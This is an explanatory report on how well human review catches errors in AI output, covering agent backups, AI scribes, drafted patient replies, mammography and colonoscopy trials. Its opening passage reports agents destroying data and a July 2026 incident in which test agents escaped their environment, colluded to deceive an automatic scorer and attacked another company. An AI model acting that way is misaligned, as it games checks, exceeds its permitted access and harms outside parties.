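- **Backups that the agent can't reach.** The owner should practise restoring them, so that nobody has to ask the agent whether recovery is possible.

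Backups can greatly reduce the losses from an agent's mistakes by making them easier to reverse. Suppose an agent wrongly empties a database once in every 5,000 tasks, and losing the data for good would cost a firm $500,000. The average loss is $100 per task, which could easily exceed the value of the agent's work. If a backup reduces the damage to $2,000 of staff time and missing recent entries, the average loss falls to $0.40 per task, even though the agent makes the mistake just as often.

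Most complaints about agents concern smaller losses. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, 622 of which involve destructive actions. A language model rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79% of all reports, and as irreversible or critical in 3.4%. The project did not verify the events, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic ones. The reports can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident.

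Limits also have to withstand an agent that looks for a way around them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The cheating led to an attack on another company's live systems, which OpenAI could not undo by discarding a code branch.

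## Clinical notes and patient replies drafted by AI

Doctors and nurses use AI to draft notes on patients' visits and replies to patients' messages. A clinician has to approve each draft. Unlike code, a note or reply can't be checked with a compiler or automated tests, so the clinician's review is usually the only check.

### Where the check is supposed to happen

An *AI scribe* is software that listens to a visit and writes the note. It usually works like this:

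1. The patient agrees to the recording, and the clinician starts an app on a phone.
2. The software transcribes the conversation, and a language model turns it into a draft note.
3. The clinician compares the draft with what they remember of the visit and corrects it. This is the check.
4. The clinician signs the note, which enters the medical record, where other clinicians will rely on it.

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes the AI scribe used at Stanford Health Care. The scribe drafts a note within minutes, with sections for the history of the illness, the examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. Another section documents that the clinician told the patient about the scribe and reviewed the draft.

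Drafted replies follow a similar path:

1. A patient sends a question through a *patient portal*, a website or app linked to their medical record.
2. A language model drafts an answer.
3. The clinician reads the question and the draft, then edits the draft or writes a reply from scratch. This is the check.
4. The clinician sends the reply, and the patient may act on it.

A clinician who signs a drafted note was at the visit and can often tell from memory when the draft is wrong. With a drafted reply, the clinician has no visit to remember and has to work out what the patient's symptoms could mean, which may take as much thought as answering without a draft.

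### How much time scribes save

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), published in NEJM AI by Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA, reports a randomised trial with 238 doctors in 14 specialties. For two months, a third of the doctors could use a scribe called Nabla, a third could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, and the rest worked as usual. Doctors with Nabla cut the time they spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. DAX made no statistically significant difference.

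The average saving per note was small. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla, to 3 minutes 49 seconds, and by 18 seconds in the control group, so the scribe accounts for about 23 seconds of the saving. But doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If it didn't affect their other notes, it saved about 80 seconds each time they used it.

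A second NEJM AI trial gave 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system a scribe from the company Abridge, in three waves. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the scribe saved about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) shows that this figure barely changes when the researchers leave out the most extreme observations. High work exhaustion affected 56.1% of clinicians without the scribe and 35.4% with it.

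A larger, non-randomised study by Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. Clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits cut their documentation time by three times as much, but only 32% used one that often, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Frequent users may be the clinicians whose work best suits a scribe, so the others might not gain as much from using one more often.

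These time savings don't measure how carefully clinicians read the drafts, and clinicians may have saved some of the time by checking less. In the UCLA trial, another 23 seconds of reading per note would have cancelled Nabla's average saving.

### How researchers count errors in notes

The UCLA researchers surveyed the doctors about errors. On a five-point scale, the doctors' average answer was that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the most common were omissions and wrong pronouns. The trial recorded one mild patient safety event. The survey covers only the errors that doctors noticed, so it can't measure the error rate p or the catch rate d.

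In Wisconsin, the researchers sampled 7,966 notes and scored their quality, apparently using a language model as the judge. The notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. Even with these good averages, a small number of notes could contain a dangerous mistake.

A pilot at the University of California, Davis, asked for more detail. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had 31 volunteer doctors rate 356 of their own drafts, usually on the day of the visit. The doctors reported three main kinds of error:

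- **Omissions**, in 18% of drafts, where the AI left out something the doctor would have included.
- **Hallucinations**, in 11.5%, where the AI made up something that nobody had discussed.
- **Accidental inclusions**, in 9.3%, where the AI misused something that people had really said. One draft recorded a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's.

About 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that the doctor thought could do serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not part of the treatment plan.

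In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. A language model, rather than the doctors who had used the scribes, searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians checked small samples of the surviving errors and agreed with 32 of 33.

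The error rate depended heavily on what the panel counted as an error. In a sample of 115 notes, 27.8% contained an error by the strict standard. Fox and colleagues then told one of the models to apply the standard of an informal review before signing, and it found something to correct in 96.5% of the same notes. A hospital comparing two suppliers' error rates therefore needs to know what each supplier counted. In the cost formula, p should be the share of notes with an error serious enough to matter, and L should describe those same errors.

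### What a clinician can catch from memory

The table sorts errors by how well a clinician's memory of the visit should help in catching them. The examples come from Fox and colleagues and from Taylor and colleagues. Neither group measured which errors clinicians catch, so the last column is a judgement based on the kind of error.

| Error | Example | Can memory catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Invented event** | A physical examination in the note of a telephone call | Yes, since the clinician knows that it didn't happen |
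| **Plan recorded as done** | A heart tracing "performed" that the patient still had to book | Usually |
| **Wrong detail** | A painkiller dose of one tablet instead of up to two | Only if the clinician remembers the exact dose |
| **Omitted diagnosis** | No mention of the gastroenteritis that the doctor had explained to the patient | Often, but nothing on the page prompts the memory |
| **Omitted remark** | A patient's account of weight loss and fatigue | Often not, especially after several more patients |

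Clinicians can check for invented details by reading the draft line by line, but to find an omission they have to recall the conversation and notice what is missing. Omissions also tend to be more common. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues in which 25 of 100 clinical summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had omissions and two had hallucinations.

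A second AI checking the note also has trouble noticing missing facts. Fox and colleagues report that language models were good at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but did little better than chance when a fact was missing. The method that caught the most omissions listed every fact in the transcript and checked the note for each one. It found only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones.

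Some errors in a note match what the clinician remembers of the visit. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes in simulated visits with an interpreter who made 20 mistakes. One scribe copied 11 of them into its notes and the other copied 12. Ten of the 20 were mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, and the scribes copied eight and ten of these. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would have heard the same mistakes during the visit, so the note would look right to them.

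The most direct evidence on how often doctors catch AI errors comes from a related document, the discharge summary that a patient takes home from hospital. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which a language model drafted 58 summaries in a children's emergency department. Doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had spelled out wrongly.

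The same doctors caught 82% of one kind of error and 27% of another. They edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that looked only at how often they made changes would have thought them thorough. The researchers judged none of the discrepancies in the final records to be seriously consequential, which suggests that the missed errors were mostly minor. But a trial with only 58 AI drafts could easily have missed a rare serious error.

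### Errors that doctors missed in drafted replies

Biro and colleagues tested the check on drafted replies in a simulation, which they published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary-care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

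- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors checked AI-drafted replies to patients and, on average, missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Only five noticed the problem with a reply about a child.

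Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed the error, at least a fifth must have edited each draft, perhaps for tone, without noticing that the advice was wrong.

Ninety per cent of the doctors nevertheless said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less watchful. If so, doctors could catch an even smaller share of the errors when drafts are more accurate.

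The study was small, and its doctors knew that no real patient would receive the replies, so some may have taken less care than usual. On the other hand, they had no patients waiting. All of them worked from drafts, so nobody knows how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. A current model might well recognise it, which would lower p, but d would still be unknown.

### How often clinicians use the drafts

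In real clinics, most drafts go unused. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including several of live systems built on GPT-4. Clinicians used 12% to 36% of the drafts. At one site, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing.

In the simulation, by contrast, more than a third of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. The results may differ because clinicians in a real clinic can ignore a draft they don't like, while Biro and colleagues asked their doctors to work through all 18. Even heavy editing is weak evidence of safety, because an edit can leave the error in place.

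Reading the drafts can use up the time they save. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University analysis of more than 55,000 messages from 2023 and 2024. Clinicians who started from a draft answered about 20 seconds faster, or 7%. But by the end of the study they used drafts for only about a fifth of messages, and the drafts appeared on the screen even when clinicians didn't want them. The researchers estimate that reading the draft as well as the patient's message takes 135% longer than reading the message alone.

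If we assume that a message takes 15 seconds to read, its draft takes another 20. If the 20-second saving already allows for reading the draft, a clinician who reads every draft and uses one in five saves 20 seconds on one message and loses a total of 80 seconds on the other four. Showing drafts only for messages where clinicians are likely to use them would avoid much of this loss, and the researchers recommend something similar.

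Other field studies also found that drafts saved little or no time. In one trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer replies. In another, 162 clinicians saved no time but reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion, perhaps because editing a draft is less tiring than writing from scratch.

A Dartmouth study from July 2026 suggests why the drafts need so much editing. The researchers used 146,000 real conversations to compare drafts from six commercial AI models with what doctors would write. The AI drafts were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details and skipped follow-up questions, according to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*. Skipping these questions is especially dangerous when the symptoms are ambiguous, because the right reply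 may be to ask for more information. Timothy Burdick, one of the researchers, says in *Writing patient messages with AI* (Today's Hospitalist) that a doctor who has to change 75% of a draft might do better to start again. The team also trained models to write more like the doctors, and thinks this could save a doctor an hour or two a day.

### A routine reply and a possible emergency

The cost formula's results vary widely between messages. In the first case below, a patient asks when a repeat blood test is due, and a wrong answer leads to another exchange of messages. In the second, a parent writes that their child is vomiting and thirsty, and a wrong answer may delay treatment for ketoacidosis.

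The catch rates, one third on average and 25% for the child with ketoacidosis, come from Biro and colleagues. The other inputs are assumptions, including clinician time at $3 a minute. The assumed error rate for the emergency is a little below the rate in Hu and colleagues' review, where about 7% of GPT-4's drafts for cancer patients risked severe harm or death.

| | Routine reply | Possible emergency |
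|---|---|---|
| Error rate of drafts, p (assumed) | 10% | 5% |
| Catch rate, d (from the simulation) | 33% | 25% |
| Cost of checking, v (assumed) | $3 | $6 |
| Cost of writing or redoing a reply, m and r (assumed) | $9 | $15 |
| Human error rate, q (assumed) | 3% | 2% |
| Cost of an error, L (assumed) | $20 | $500,000 |
| **Average cost, sent unchecked** | $2.00 | $25,000 |
| **Average cost, checked** | $4.63 | $18,756 |
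| **Average cost, written by hand** | $9.60 | $10,015 |

For the routine question, checking the draft costs $3 and saves about 37 cents, so sending it unread is cheapest. But a person or a system must first establish that the message is routine, and the parent of a child with ketoacidosis may think they are asking about a stomach bug. On these figures, checking all the supposedly routine messages is cheaper than checking none if more than about one in 2,400 is really an emergency.

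For the possible emergency, writing the reply by hand is far better than checking a draft, because 3.75% of checked drafts would still be wrong, compared with 2% of handwritten replies. The draft would be worth using only if the clinician caught at least 60% of the errors, rather than 25%. The 2% is an assumption, and if doctors writing by hand got more than 3.75% of such replies wrong, the checked draft would be better.

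A ten-minute phone call to the parent would cost $30, and the calls would pay for themselves if one in 16,000 prevented a wrong reply. A clinic could therefore turn off AI drafts for messages that mention worrying symptoms and have a nurse call instead. The software that picks out those messages would have to miss very few emergencies, which the clinic could test on old messages.

### The case for the tools

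Primary-care doctors typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, or 36 seconds per message, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. Doctors that short of time will make mistakes even without AI. A tool that saves no time may still be worth having if it leaves them less exhausted, as the Wisconsin AI scribe seems to have done. It also replaced paid human scribes. The number of clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, and the health system's costs fell by $4.4 million.

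Notes written by people contain errors too, so q is not zero. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by an AI scribe vendor in which raters found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of doctors' own notes on the same visits. They also cite a study of five standard cases in which blinded raters scored notes from eleven AI scribes lower on every measure than notes from eighteen human note-takers.

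AI did better with discharge summaries in a study of 1,294 hospital stays, described in Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*. Twelve doctors, who didn't know which summaries came from AI, approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of those written by clinicians. The AI worked from the written record, so it couldn't transcribe a conversation incorrectly. But the doctors were judging whether a summary was fit to sign, and evidence from drafted replies suggests that doctors can approve text that contains a serious error.

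### Treating a signature as a check

In Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device. Fox and colleagues explain that this classification depends on the review. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 scribes are in use and none is regulated as a medical device. The patient organisation Healthwatch England found that scribes had got drugs and diagnoses wrong.

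A signature establishes who is responsible for a note, but it doesn't show how long the clinician spent reading it or which errors they caught. The number of edits doesn't show this either, because an unedited note may have needed no changes. Taylor and colleagues found that doctors left 14.9% of 960 AI notes entirely unedited, and in their quality ratings doctors had no concerns about 68% of the drafts.

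A hospital can measure the error rate and the catch rate by comparing a sample of drafts with the signed versions and the recordings, as long as patients have agreed to that use. Yesil recommends comparing drafts with final records, and NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to audit their clinical documentation. The hospital should break down the results by type of error, because an overall catch rate for the children's emergency department would have hidden the difference between 82% for one type and 27% for another.

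Clinicians could also use the results to decide where to look. Fox and colleagues recommend reading five things closely before signing: allergies and medicines, examinations, the patient's identity, the diagnosis, and plans that the note records as done. This takes less time than reading every line equally closely. A clinician could also write down the diagnosis and the main points of the plan before opening the draft, then check the draft against them for omissions.

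Patients can catch some of the remaining errors if they see the text. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a woman who had agreed to AI transcription and later found a false statement about drug use in a medical letter. She knew at once that it was wrong. A parent who receives a reassuring reply about a stomach bug cannot tell at once whether it is correct, because they wrote to the doctor to find out what was wrong.

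## AI readings of scans and diagnoses

An AI's reading of a scan is harder to check than an AI-drafted note, which the doctor who signs it can compare with what they remember of the visit. If the AI finds no sign of cancer, a radiologist can look at the same image, but both may miss the same tumour. The error may go unnoticed until the patient feels a lump a year or two later, by which time the cancer may be fatal.

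Researchers can instead test the software and the staff together. They randomly assign thousands of patients to care with or without AI, then count the illnesses missed in each group. Such a trial can show whether patients as a group are safer with AI, but not whether anyone misread a particular patient's scan.

### Sensitivity and specificity

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease who test positive for it. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease who test negative. Both figures matter in screening because most people screened are healthy.

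In a large Swedish trial, about 67 in every 10,000 women who had standard breast screening had a cancer detected at the screening or in roughly the next two years. The screening found about 50 of these cancers, a sensitivity of 74%. Out of the same 10,000 women, radiologists also called back about 145 healthy women for more tests, a specificity of 98.5%. About one in four of the women they called back had cancer.

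A program that labelled every scan normal would be right 99.3% of the time and would miss every cancer, so overall accuracy is nearly useless here. If specificity fell by one percentage point, radiologists would call back about 99 more healthy women in every 10,000 screened, twice the number of cancers they find. Missed cancers and false alarms need separate values of L, because a missed cancer may be fatal, while a false alarm usually leads to some worry and further tests.

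### How the Swedish trial used AI

The trial is called MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence. It enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Half of the women in MASAI had this standard double reading. For the other half, an AI score determined how many radiologists read the scan, as Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe:

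1. Software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, which was 7.2% of the total.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had instructions to show the marks only at the end of their reading.
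4. The radiologists cleared the woman or recalled her for more tests. They could first take a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. For the riskiest 1% of scans, their instructions were to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The scores separated high-risk scans from low-risk ones well. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found a cancer in one of every 14 scans that scored 10, but in only about one of every 5,000 that scored 1 to 7. A second reader is therefore far more likely to have a cancer to find in a scan that scored 10.

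The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, cancers that a screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next one, or within two years if no more screenings are due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported it after follow-up of the women.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
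|---|---|---|
| **Women in the analysis** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Readings by radiologists** | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| **Women recalled** | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| **Recalled women without cancer** | 772 | 765 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

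Before the trial, the researchers decided that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that the 12% fall was not statistically significant but still concludes that the results confirm a role for AI in screening.

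The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates in the table correspond to only 11 fewer interval cancers, about 82 with AI and 93 without. Without AI, most of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening or never. Measured sensitivity rises whether the extra cancers are dangerous ones, where early detection can save a life, or ones that would never have caused symptoms, where it leads to needless treatment. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that MASAI measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor this kind of overdiagnosis. One reassuring sign is that radiologists found three of the least aggressive early growths with AI and three without.

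### Why the trial can replace a check on each scan

About 92% of the scans in the AI group had one radiologist instead of two because of their AI score. Nobody then confirmed that each woman's score was right. The remaining radiologist could see the score before deciding, so their reading was not an independent check.

The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, expecting a high score to make them more alert to cancer and a low one to make them less likely to raise a false alarm. But a wrongly low score could lead a radiologist to overlook a tumour. If this happens often, the trial will record extra interval cancers, whether the software, the radiologist or both were at fault. The trial can therefore measure the harm from automation bias without identifying individual cases.

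As a safeguard, the researchers could also have stopped the trial if the detection rate with AI had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 participants, the rate was 6.1 with AI and 5.1 with standard reading.

Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whose scans the software put in the riskiest group. Recalling all of them automatically would have alarmed many more healthy women. The results therefore apply to this combination of software, rules and people. The trial took place in one Swedish programme, with one brand of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists. A clinic with less experienced radiologists can't assume it would get the same results.

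Software updates also change the tool a hospital is using. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, which would send more cancers to two readers. The share of interval cancers with a top score stayed at about 45%. A different update could make some results worse.

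AI may also improve detection overall but worsen it for some types of cancer. Radiologists found more cancers in total with AI than without it, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 versus 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to keep counting cancers by type after a programme adopts the software.

### Doctors given wrong advice

MASAI counted the cancers the whole system missed but did not measure how often radiologists corrected the AI. Experiments can measure this by giving doctors advice that the researchers know is wrong.

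In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. They believed an AI had suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from the RSNA press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

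| Radiologists | Number | Correct rating after correct advice | Correct rating after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's advice was correct, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the AI got right would see little difference between them. More experienced radiologists did better when the advice was wrong, but even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, then gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

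These figures do not show what would happen in a real clinic. The researchers invented the suggestions, and a wrong rating could not hurt anyone. The radiologists received advice on every scan, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have got right on their own. The advice was also wrong far more often than a good system's would be. An inexperienced radiologist would rate about 62% of scans correctly if the advice were wrong on 30% of them, and about 77% if it were wrong on only 5% and nothing else changed. But radiologists who rarely see mistakes may look for them less carefully.

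A newer experiment, published in July 2026 by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, used a commercial AI and did include readings without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers went through 60 scans without AI, then read them again with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that their fixations on these scans were also slightly shorter and less frequent with AI.

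The misleading advice in this case was a missing mark, and the readers coped better with unnecessary ones. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, up from 21% without AI. The software displayed a percentage score with each mark, and the low scores may have reassured them. On one healthy scan, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did so after seeing marks scored at 10% and 35%. Chen's team suggests that developers concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss a false mark. However, scans with at least four marks took longer to read, with a median of 34 seconds compared with 25 seconds for scans with none.

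The experiment is small, and the researchers chose an unusually large share of scans that the AI got wrong. Even if its result holds in practice, it doesn't contradict MASAI, because automation bias can be severe on the scans that the AI gets wrong while patients as a group benefit. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses ten. If radiologists' sensitivity on those ten falls by 32 percentage points, they miss about three more cancers than without AI. They still find more overall if the marks help them notice at least four of the other 90 that they would otherwise have overlooked.

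### Advice from a language model

A trial in Pakistan tested how wrong AI advice affects general diagnosis. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

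In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who received unchanged AI advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, while those who received advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, and the scores cover all six cases, the effect on those three was about twice the difference between these averages.

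Training did not make the doctors immune to bad advice, but it may still have helped. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. The doctors' willingness to follow bad advice may also have little to do with whether it comes from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

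Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The trial did not establish why doctors using GPT-4 scored so much lower than GPT-4 alone.

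Sánchez suggests that the form of the advice matters. A mark on a mammogram points to a spot that a radiologist can inspect in seconds. A language model's diagnosis is a conclusion in fluent prose, and checking it may take almost as much reasoning as making the diagnosis. In the cost formula, v is close to m, so a doctor in a hurry has a strong incentive to skip the check.

The 92% is a poor reason to remove the doctor, because written cases come with the relevant facts already selected, while a doctor with a real patient has to decide what to ask and examine. Newer models would probably score higher than GPT-4, but a higher score on written cases would still not measure how many illnesses go undetected in a clinic. MASAI could measure that for breast cancer because it followed real patients.

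### Whether doctors lose skill

The formula treats the human error rate q as fixed, but using AI could change it. If doctors become worse at working alone, the hospital loses more when the software fails or is unavailable. Doctors may also become worse at noticing when the software is wrong.

The first direct evidence came from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

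Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked with the AI off, that rate was 22.4% among 648 patients. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy. A change in the mix of reasons could affect how many patients had adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

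Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a response with the same title, warn against treating the result as a reason to abandon AI. They suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention from watching every frame for polyps to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They think this shift becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori reply that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and call for rigorous trials.

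A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
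|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven inexperienced** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Six experienced** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. They seemed to keep part of it afterwards, but that difference disappeared after adjustment for patients' age, sex and other factors. On average, their last phase came well over a year after their first, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in that last phase.

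The two studies can both be right. In Poland, the doctors were still using AI on other days, while in Norway they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marks might need some time to resume searching without them. Even a temporary effect could matter for a patient whose colonoscopy falls on a day when the system is down.

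Whether a clinic should accept such a loss depends partly on how often it uses the AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the rate drops by 6 points whenever the AI is off, a clinic still raises its overall rate by using AI in more than about 43% of colonoscopies.

However, the 8.1 points may be too high. Budzyń and colleagues point out in their reply that doctors in the trials' comparison groups may have become worse from using AI on other patients. If they had already lost 6 points, the true gain from AI would be only 2.1 points, and the clinic would need to use it in about 74% of colonoscopies to break even.

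The same problem could have affected MASAI, because the same radiologists read scans for both groups. They rolled a die before each session to decide whether to use AI. But without AI, they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, which matches the rate the researchers had assumed when planning the trial, based on the existing programme. So there is no obvious sign that using AI made them worse at standard reading.

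### AI that decides without a clinician

Among the screening and detection systems in Sánchez's October 2026 review, only one made the decision without a clinician. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. In a 2018 trial of 900 people with diabetes, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The system had to show in a prospective trial that it met accuracy targets the researchers had set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration.

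Suppose 100 of 1,000 people with diabetes have the condition. At those rates, the AI would miss about 13 of them and refer about 84 people without it to a specialist. Those errors are easier to accept than similar ones in an emergency, because retinopathy usually develops slowly and a later screening can find a missed case. For patients who would otherwise not see an eye specialist, finding 87 of 100 cases is much better than finding none. The trial measured accuracy but did not test whether fewer people went blind, so its evidence is less complete than MASAI's on interval cancers.

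MASAI does not justify letting software clear scans without a radiologist. In the interim analysis, 30,464 women in the AI group had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found cancer in only six of them. If software alone had cleared those scans, radiologists would have done about two-thirds fewer readings and missed six of the 244 cancers they found. A screening programme might accept that, but those six are only the cancers that a single radiologist found, and some women came back for tests because they had reported symptoms. A programme that wants software to clear scans alone would need a new trial that counts interval cancers under that rule.

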